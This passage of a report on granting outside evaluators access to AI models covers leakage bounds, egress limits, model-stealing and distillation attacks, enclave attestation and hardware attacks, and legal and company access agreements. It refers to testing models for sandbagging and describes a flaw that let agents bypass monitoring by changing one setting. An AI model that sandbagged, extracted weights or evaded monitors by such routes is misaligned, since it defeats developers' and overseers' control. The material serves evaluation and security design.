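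If the work is unfinished on 30 June, the developer could release the model on schedule and let the evaluator continue on the hosted checkpoint. A finding in July would come too late to delay the release, but unless the developer had published the weights, it could still withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards.

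## Measuring how much of the model each right reveals

A developer that ends an evaluator's access can't take back the outputs the evaluator already has. So before granting a right, the developer needs to estimate how much the resulting outputs could reveal about the model. Quantitative information flow, a branch of security theory, measures this in bits.

### Leakage in bits

The measure in Smith (2012), *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage*, is based on guessing. An observer has some chance of guessing a secret in one try, sees the system's output, and then has a better chance. If $p(x)$ is the probability of secret $x$ and $y$ is the output, the leakage $L$ is

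$$V_{\text{before}} = \max_x p(x), \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_x p(x \mid y), \qquad L = \log_2 \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}.$$

Each bit of leakage doubles the observer's chance of guessing correctly. If a model could have any of 1,024 equally likely designs, a yes-or-no answer that rules out half of them leaks one bit, because it raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512.

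An older approach measures the average amount of information revealed, which can hide a serious leak. Suppose two faulty programs handle a secret of 80 random bits. The first always prints 10 of them, while the second prints all 80 one time in eight and otherwise prints nothing. Both reveal 10 bits on average, but an observer of the first program still has to guess 70 bits, while an observer of the second has better than a one-in-eight chance of learning the whole secret. The guessing measure gives 10 bits for the first program and 77 for the second.

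### What an egress limit guarantees

Nobody can calculate the exact leakage from a large model, because that would require the probability of every possible set of weights. The developer can still put a ceiling on it by limiting egress, the amount of data that leaves the protected environment. If only $B$ bits can leave, there are at most $2^B$ different messages. Each message contributes at most $V_{\text{before}}$ to the sum above, because $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ is never larger than $p(x)$. Therefore

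$$V_{\text{after}} \le 2^B\, V_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \le B.$$

An egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave the datacentre, caps what an evaluator can steal, whatever rights they have and however clever the attack is. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) put it in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, an adversary can't steal more than 10 gigabytes of anything if only 10 gigabytes leave the datacentre. Anthropic uses egress limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). For outside evaluations, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for data that would bound the risk of extraction, though the parts specific to evaluation still need to be built and tested.

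Egress limits also combine more simply than rights do. Two rights can together reveal weights that neither covers alone, but two grants limited to $B_1$ and $B_2$ bits leak at most $B_1 + B_2$ bits in total, even if their holders pool everything.

The guarantee covers only what the developer counts, and an output can carry information in its timing as well as its contents. A program could signal a 1 by answering late and a 0 by answering promptly. The developer can prevent most of this leakage by returning results in batches at fixed times.

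### How much data each right releases

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, so the weights fill 2 terabytes. It has 100 layers, and each token's activation at each layer is a list of 16,384 numbers, also 2 bytes each. One token's activations fill $100 \times 16{,}384 \times 2$ bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| What leaves | For one token | For a million tokens | Compared with the weights |
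|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at every layer | 3.3 MB | 3.3 TB | 164 per cent |
| All the logits | 200 kB | 200 GB | 10 per cent |
| Activations at layer 20 | 33 kB | 33 GB | 1.6 per cent |
| The text itself | 17 bits | 2 MB | about a millionth |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 MB | a millionth |

The sandbagging test used 400 test prompts and 400 ordinary ones. If each prompt were 1,000 tokens long, the probe scores would fill 1.6 megabytes and the activations at layer 20 would fill 26 gigabytes. A limit of 2 megabytes would allow the scores and block the activations.

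These volumes are upper limits on what the evaluator learns about the weights, and the true amount may be far lower. An evaluator who sent the same token a million times would receive 3.3 terabytes of activations containing only 3.3 megabytes of distinct data. Even when the prompts vary, the activations mostly contain information about the prompts. The first row of the table therefore shows that the volume of data offers no protection, not that a million tokens reveal the model. The developer would need some other argument that the release is safe.

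A limit also shouldn't be set just below 2 terabytes, because a thief may be able to compress the weights and remove much less than their raw size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model's weights 16-fold with little loss of accuracy.

Compression can help the defender too. Rinberg and colleagues compressed ordinary chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing a word. A developer could apply the limit to the compressed text, which would leave less room for smuggled weights because those are harder to compress. Mathematics answers shrank to 3 or 4 per cent of their original size when the model rewrote them briefly before compression, but this would suit evaluators poorly because they may need the exact wording as evidence.

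### What restricted interfaces have revealed

Developers once sold access to token scores without realising how much the scores revealed. The toy model shows how this happens. It computes three logits from the two numbers in its last activation, so the logit for "56" always equals the logit for "54" minus the logit for "blue". That gives 3 = 2 − (−1) for the honest answer and 1 = 2 − 1 for the dishonest one. Logits from many prompts would vary in only two independent ways, so an observer could infer that the last activation has two numbers. Real models compute perhaps 100,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, and the same kind of pattern reveals their width, which is the number of values in a layer's activation.

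In 2024, two groups found this pattern in commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The copy was nearly exact, apart from a change of coordinates that the outputs don't determine. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. They estimated that extracting the final layers of those versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments.

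In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. Their measurements pointed to 4,600 or slightly more. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the estimate up.

The final layer is a small part of a model, with about 1.6 billion weights in the invented example, or 0.16 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The result still mattered to developers because they had assumed that such an interface revealed no weights.

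Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One setting they changed was logit bias, which lets users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. It has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model's answer within a required format, so removing it makes the service less useful.

Accounts differ on what providers now offer. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says most commercial providers have removed logit bias and show a score only for the token the model chose. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) says the usual maximum is 20 token probabilities. An evaluator's contract should therefore state the number of scores per token, because "access to logits" could mean one score or 100,000.

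Even one score per token reveals something about a model's size. Ellis and colleagues tested 32 open models and estimated their width with an average error of 23 per cent, getting it exactly right for four. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, with average errors of about 50 per cent for models above three billion weights. This took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically around 400 billion per model, so an evaluator limited to a few million tokens could not do it. They did not try it on commercial models.

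Text output alone can reveal a model's approximate size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated size by asking models obscure factual questions, reasoning that a model needs more weights to store more facts. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 per cent of 93 open models of known size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, derived minimum sizes from how well models continue famous texts. Since any customer can estimate a model's approximate size, a developer has little reason to refuse an evaluator logits merely to hide it.

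Logits can also reveal the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. The researchers could predict the sphere's size and material from the highest logits, although the question mentioned neither. A stored log of logits may therefore reveal something about the evaluator's secret questions, so it needs the same label as the questions. The developer's hidden instructions are also at risk. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from model outputs.

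The same leak can be useful to an evaluator. Finlayson and colleagues found that the pattern in a model's logits works as a signature, precise enough to tell one checkpoint of a small open model from the ones saved just before and after it. With enough logits, an evaluator could check whether the model on sale has the same signature as the one it tested, unless the developer has hidden the pattern to prevent theft.

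### Secrets too small for a limit to protect

An egress limit protects a secret only if the secret is much larger than the limit. The table applies a limit of 2 megabytes to the invented model.

| Secret | Approximate size | Protection from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | Strong: room for a millionth |
| The final layer | 3.3 GB | Strong: room for less than a thousandth |
| A training method described in 20 tokens | 43 bytes | None |
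| The number of weights, to the nearest factor of two | a few bits | None |

Two megabytes can hold about 47,000 sentences of 20 tokens, and any one of them could contain the idea a competitor needs. Hurel and colleagues call this risk capability reconstruction.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, describes leakage measures that score each guess by its value to the adversary, so that guessing one valuable detail can count for more than guessing a billion weights. The ceiling of $B$ bits applies to these measures too, but it doesn't protect a valuable detail that is only four bits long. For secrets this small, the developer has to rely on the need-to-know labels described earlier and keep training documents away from any program whose output the evaluator receives.

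Imitation is harder to fit into the table because it copies a model's abilities but not its weights. In **distillation**, a company trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

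If those 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would fill about 34 gigabytes, under 2 per cent of the size of the invented model's weights. A developer watching only for terabyte-sized transfers would have missed them. Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way typically perform significantly worse than the original, but a competitor may be satisfied with most of the ability at a small part of the cost.

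An evaluation with 800 prompts produces one twenty-thousandth as many exchanges, so it is a poor source for general imitation. The risk is greater if the outputs focus on one rare skill. Several hundred worked solutions to difficult hacking problems could be good training material, and the earlier experiments with Oak showed how much a single solved challenge can change a model that already has most of the skill.

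Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a larger Claude model could help a smaller one with only ten bits of information. The smaller model attempted a problem, asked the larger one ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revised the solution after getting the answers. Of the problems that the smaller model had first failed and a stronger model had solved, it now solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

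The larger model's answers explain only part of the result. On school mathematics problems, the small model recovered 23 per cent with the larger model's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. On competition mathematics, it did better answering its own questions. The larger model had also seen the correct solutions before it answered. Even complete success would give the receiver the answer to one problem, without the ability to solve the next. The experiment is a reason to be careful with small outputs about dangerous questions, but weak evidence that a few bits can transfer a skill.

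### Noise and rounding

A developer could also make the outputs it releases less exact. Carlini and colleagues found that adding noise to the logits made the recovered final layer less accurate. They added the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated, because a user could average out noise that changed with each request. They could still find a model's width when its weights were stored at lower precision, which slightly disturbs every output. Finlayson and colleagues also obtained their estimate despite existing random variation in the answers from an OpenAI interface.

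These experiments measured the damage to the thief's copy, but a developer also needs to know the damage to the evaluation. In a simple model, suppose a probe's scores for honest and deceptive answers follow two bell curves with averages 2 apart and standard deviations of 1. With the alarm set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the probe catches 64 per cent of deceptive answers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces that to 41 per cent, and doubling that standard deviation reduces it to 23 per cent.

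Noise does much less harm to averages than to single scores. Over 400 prompts, noise of 1 raises the standard error of the average score from 0.05 to about 0.07, which hardly matters when the two averages are 2 apart. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is deceptive overall can therefore tolerate noise that would make a judgement about any single answer unreliable.

Rounding reduces detection less in this example. If the server rounds each score to one of 16 levels spaced 0.6 apart, the probe still catches about 63 per cent of deceptive answers. Each score then takes 4 bits instead of 16, so the guaranteed maximum leakage falls to a quarter. Adding noise does not lower that maximum by itself. A noisy 16-bit score reveals less than a clean one, but it still uses 16 bits of the egress limit, and the developer would need a separate calculation to show how much less it reveals.

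Tlaie and Farrell include differential privacy among the safeguards for outside evaluations. It adds just enough noise that including or removing any one record barely changes the published result. This suits training data, where the secret may be a single person's record, but it is poorly suited to weights, because all of them together shape every output and noise strong enough to hide them would also hide the model's behaviour.

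Some defences would mislead an evaluator. Carlini and colleagues showed that a developer can add false dimensions to the final layer, and made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024. An evaluator studying that layer would be analysing the false dimensions as well, so a developer that uses this defence should tell the evaluator.

For the sandbagging test, rounded scores for every token are better than noisy scores or a single average. At 4 bits each, the 800,000 scores take up only 0.4 megabytes. They also let the evaluator see which words triggered the probe.

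## Enforcing access with enclaves, secure rooms and remote interfaces

Limits on egress and on individual rights work only if a machine enforces them, and so far that machine has been the developer's own server. This lets the developer read the evaluator's secret questions as they arrive, and the evaluator can't tell which checkpoint answered them. If the evaluator ran the machine, it could copy the weights. An **enclave** is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read, so it could hold both the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights.

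### How an enclave proves what it is running

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. According to Anthropic, even the core of the operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and debugging tools that could reveal or alter a program don't work inside it.

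*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how an outsider can remotely check a machine that runs enclaves. At the factory, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops.

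The next step is to measure the software. A hash function $H$ turns a file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same string. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. A common way to combine the results is

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1},\, H(c_i)),$$

where $c_i$ is the code of layer $i$. Changing one character in any layer changes the final value.

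The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, and this signed report is called the **attestation**. Before sending anything secret, each side checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the measurements match the software it expects. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, then sends its data. In the sandbagging test, the developer would send the weights and the evaluator would send the hacking questions.

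A matching measurement shows which software is running, but that software may be unsafe. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the report. Trask and colleagues therefore want remote logins and similar features removed, and they want both sides to be able to inspect the software. They also want anyone to be able to rebuild it from public source code and get an identical file, so that a single honest person who gets a different measurement can expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, can't be checked this way because their code is secret, so everyone has to trust the chip's maker for those.

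### Hiding the code as well as the data

An enclave normally protects a customer's data from the cloud company. It can also protect two customers from each other, but both have to agree on the program before sending their data. For example, two millionaires could learn which of them is richer by approving a program that compares their bank balances, outputs the answer and deletes everything.

An evaluation is harder because the program may contain secrets. The developer's code for running the model can reveal its architecture, and the evaluator's code can reveal its methods. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code, while the software guarantees that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list. Running a model mostly consists of additions, multiplications and other standard operations from public libraries, none of which needs a network. This makes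 it possible to be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't sending the evaluator's questions anywhere.

The agreed result still leaves the enclave, and hidden code could conceal other information in it. An evaluator's program could encode some of the weights in a list of scores. If the developer also receives the results, its program could encode the questions in them. An enclave therefore needs an egress limit on what each side receives.

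### The double-blind pilot

Anthropic and the UK's AI institute tried a simpler version in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the enclave held GPT-2, a small, old model, and questions from a biology dataset. Both sides had to approve the computation. Anthropic could read the code that fed questions to the model, but not the questions. Once the model and data were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial tested the procedure without putting any real secret at risk, since the model and dataset were both public. According to Trask and colleagues, it used only five rows of data.

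Trask and colleagues describe a trial with real secrets, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are proprietary. AVERI, an institute that works on AI evaluation, tested it with reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

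For the AILuminate test, the model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud, and Intel's TDX protected the main processor's memory. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the side that starts the enclave gains only one extra power, the ability to switch it off. Each side can upload a mock model or mock questions so that the other can write compatible code. Both then upload the real material and review each other's code, which OpenMined's PySyft software runs only after both have approved it. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The paper describes the method but gives no scores for the model.

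The pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with public components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI couldn't inspect all of this code and the approved list didn't cover it, so AVERI knowingly accepted the risk that it could leak the prompts. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

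Trask and colleagues say an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. AVERI was hiding its questions from Google on a machine Google held, and Google checked the proof that they were hidden. This still gives better protection than an ordinary API, but an evaluator that distrusted the developer would want another company to host the machine and would want to do its own check of the attestation.

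The model was also small enough for one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The invented model in the previous section had 2 terabytes of weights, which alone would fill 25 such GPUs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes current enclave systems as typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of machines, but they found that computing costs were no longer the main obstacle and that legal agreements and code review took more effort. That would be a particular problem for the sandbagging test, because the evaluator works in rounds and each new probe might need another review.

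An audit run in an enclave covers only the weights loaded into it, and customers may be using different ones. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed audit results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are dealing with an audited model. For this to work, the service they use would also have to prove which model it is running. The paper tests a prototype on Amazon's enclaves.

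### An interface for looking inside

Sampling wouldn't be enough for the sandbagging test, but if the enclave returned raw activations, the developer would lose control of the data it wanted to protect. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes putting a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" inside the enclave to give evaluators the signals they need without the raw weights. The paper's controlled exit, mentioned in the previous section, would then check everything leaving the enclave.

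If, for example, the analyst asked for one probe's scores at layer 20 on 800 prompts, the interface would pass on only those scores, and the exit stage would check that they were in the agreed format and within the egress limit. The two sides could review the interface once and then allow any request that stayed within its rules, without a code review in every round.

The paper also describes three ways to set up the system, each requiring the parties to trust different people, so that more developers might accept at least one. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use. When the paper appeared, the instrumentation layer had been designed but not built or tested.

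One experiment suggests that part of such a layer is feasible. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, captured activations inside an enclave. It used the UK AI Security Institute's vllm-lens software on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma also say that Pour Demain demonstrated controls on access. They wrote the post for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service Pour Demain used. GLM-5.1's weights are public, however, so the experiment didn't have to protect a developer's secrets.

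The enclave made these runs 33 to 38 per cent slower, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. Normally the main processor records a long sequence of GPU instructions once and replays it for every token. To capture activations, it has to send the instructions one at a time, and an enclave encrypts this traffic. The vllm-lens software slowed the model more than the enclave did. In one set of timings, it raised the time for a task from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, about three and a half times as long, and the enclave added a further 38 per cent, bringing it to 2.168 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesign could recover some of the lost speed by slowing down only the layers under study.

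### Attacks on enclaves

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on enclaves, disclosed in October 2025, that requires physical access to the machine. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that observes the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption turns the same data into the same coded text each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secret keys. The attack worked against both Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. With keys taken from an Intel machine, the researchers could forge attestations. They could also pass NVIDIA's checks while running GPU programs without protection.

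Whoever has the machine could use such a forgery to present an ordinary server as an enclave. A developer could then read the evaluator's questions, or an evaluator could obtain the weights.

The manufacturers say their products aren't meant to stop such attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues point out that the manufacturers expect the data centre's operator to keep the machine physically safe, while many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The Hacker News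 found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed that a malicious host could recover users' prompts from an Intel TDX enclave without reading its memory. The host watched which parts of memory the program used while it turned text into tokens. For two open models, the average similarity between the recovered prompts and the originals was 91.5 and 94.2 per cent. The host needs only one run to recover a prompt, so the attack directly threatens secret test questions.

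Intel's threat model makes software developers responsible for preventing this kind of leak. In *TDXRay*, a notice about the same research, AMD classes the techniques as known and outside what its own product is meant to prevent. Hornetz and colleagues, who include Google employees, found a partial remedy. They replaced the tokenization table with one that hides which entry the program looks up. Lookups took at least 50 times as long but still only microseconds per token, which is short compared with the time needed to run the model.

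In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack on AMD's enclaves. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations. When a manufacturer can fix a flaw with new firmware, users can protect themselves by refusing to send data to any chip whose attestation shows an older version.

To guard against physical attacks, Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular chips known to be in one. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing AI chips in enclosures that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. They believe this is technically feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

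### Secure rooms, interfaces and enclaves compared

A **secure room** is a place on the developer's premises where evaluators work on machines with no outside network connection, and staff check whatever the evaluators take out. A **research interface** is a remote service, run by the developer, that lets evaluators perform particular operations on the model. *TRUCE* (2024) describes another option, in which a third party trusted by both sides runs the evaluation on its own machines. The comparison below is a judgement based on how each arrangement works.

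| Arrangement | Rights it can enforce | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | All except copying weights, including programs that read weights | The visitors and the staff who check what leaves | The developer |
| Research interface | Each operation the developer has built, with limits on layers, prompts and requests | Its own engineers, who must find combinations of rights that reveal too much | The developer |
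| Enclave | Each operation in the approved software, with proof of which software is running | The chip makers, whoever has the machine and the reviewers of the code | The same people |
| Trusted third party | Each operation the third party allows | The third party | The third party |

Secure rooms suit evaluators who don't yet know what they are looking for, because evaluators there can try a new program without waiting for someone to build an interface for it. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible. A METR researcher has since worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, so on-site evaluation is feasible for at least a few people. A secure room does little to protect the evaluator's secrets, since the developer owns the machines and could record everything typed on them.

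A research interface enforces narrow grants best, because it can check every request against the analyst's token. The evaluator still has to trust the developer about which checkpoint produced the answers. An enclave reduces the need for that trust, but if the developer can't see the prompts or answers, it can't notice an evaluator using a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. The two sides could agree on a monitoring program that runs inside the enclave and reports only serious alarms. The evaluator would need to inspect that program carefully, since an alarm could reveal something about the evaluator's questions.

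The arrangements can also be combined. A research interface could run inside an enclave, as the ICML paper proposes, on a machine kept in a third party's locked room. A physical attack would then require the third party's help or a break-in.

### Rights that no pilot has supported

The Gemini pilot showed that an enclave can support sampling when both the weights and the prompts are secret. No published pilot has done the same for activations, gradients or fine-tuning.

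Access to activations is the closest to practical use because of the experiment with GLM-5.1. A pilot with a closed model would also have to show that the exit checks work against an evaluator trying to extract the weights. Pour Demain's proposed interface also includes steering and gradients with respect to the input, but the published timings cover only capturing activations. Gradients need different software because computing them means working backwards through the layers, which systems built to answer prompts quickly generally don't do. Because raw gradients can reveal weights, the interface might also have to run the whole gradient search itself.

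Tinfoil (2026) reports that it worked with a partner, Workshop Labs, to measure the cost of fine-tuning Kimi K2-Thinking in an enclave. This shows that fine-tuning can run in an enclave, although the model's weights were public and the work wasn't an outside evaluation.

Fine-tuning in an enclave would prevent the developer from seeing the solved hacking challenges that the evaluator used as training examples. It would also make the new checkpoint easier to delete. If the only copies were encrypted with keys that existed only inside the enclave, switching the enclave off would make them unreadable. The software would need to hash the new weights after training, since the original attestation covers only what the enclave loaded at the start. Until someone builds this, an evaluator who wants to fine-tune a closed model has to use the developer's systems.

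## What laws and company agreements grant in practice

An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to fine-tune a closed model or even read its activations. The developer can offer that cooperation, or a law can compel it. So far, lawmakers have mostly required outside checks and left evaluators and developers to negotiate the specific access rights.

### The law in Europe and the United States

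The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. As Charnock and colleagues note, an appendix to the Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory may skip this if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

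The Code requires "adequate" access and gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. In the sandbagging test, these terms would cover sampling and help protect the secret questions. The Code doesn't list activations or fine-tuning as part of this post-release access, although fine-tuning exposed Oak.

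The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may do this when a developer's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The request must state its purpose and reasons, as a need-to-know rule would require. It must also set a deadline for providing access, but it doesn't have to set one for ending it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers took effect in August 2026.

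American state laws concentrate on audits and reports. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An outside evaluation could supply evidence for such a summary, but these provisions don't themselves give an evaluator any right over a model.

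Anthropic describes the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge whether it granted a great deal of access or very little. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, those three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release.

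### Access by job and access by task

In September 2026 two chief executives promised more than the Accord's wording requires. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access.

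Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This was a large change from METR's previous work on Anthropic's models. For a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and could see its reasoning. That is half the time in the Code's example, though METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

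OpenAI bases evaluators' access on the task. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers got models intended for release by default, and deeper access, such as to helpful-only models, when an evaluation required it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, applies a similar rule inside the company. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs", which is close to a plain-English statement of least privilege.

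The table compares the arrangements, using the companies' and evaluators' own descriptions.

| Arrangement | People and period | What they may examine | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment team can | Use internal tools and systems |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | In the first stage: selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of flagged behaviour | Run independent tests and question researchers |
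| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Analyse them with Goodfire's platform |
| METR at OpenAI (intended) | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sample checkpoints, set priorities and run experiments that try to draw out misbehaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected alignment evaluations; past transcripts; safety documents | Query the models and use some of Transluce's own tests |

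Anthropic's rule gives METR's staff roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, in effect copying a row of the access matrix. Nobody has to predict each kind of access METR will need, but METR's access may change whenever Anthropic changes what its risk team can see. OpenAI's agreements specify each permission in the matrix separately, so a later reorganisation is less likely to change them by accident.

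The table lists no explicit right to fine-tune, although METR's experiments at OpenAI might include fine-tuning. Goodfire can analyse the model's internals, but it reports mainly to OpenAI. An evaluator testing for hidden hacking skill and reporting the results to the public would therefore need rights beyond those OpenAI has described for any one of the four.

The table doesn't show who can end each arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in some detail but doesn't mention early termination. In practice, each company controls the building, laptops and accounts, so either could end the access in an afternoon. A contract can't prevent that, but it can require the developer to give a reason that the evaluator may publish.

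### When the evaluator can't name the rights in advance

Least privilege requires someone to list what a task needs. The main objection to applying it to outside evaluation is that an evaluator looking for anything that might be wrong can't make that list.

METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 is good evidence for the objection. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw METR found, in which Anthropic's software monitored agents' activity only if it had labelled that activity as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting altered the label and let an agent bypass the monitoring. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator listing the rights it needed before the pilot would probably not have thought to ask for the code that labels activity.

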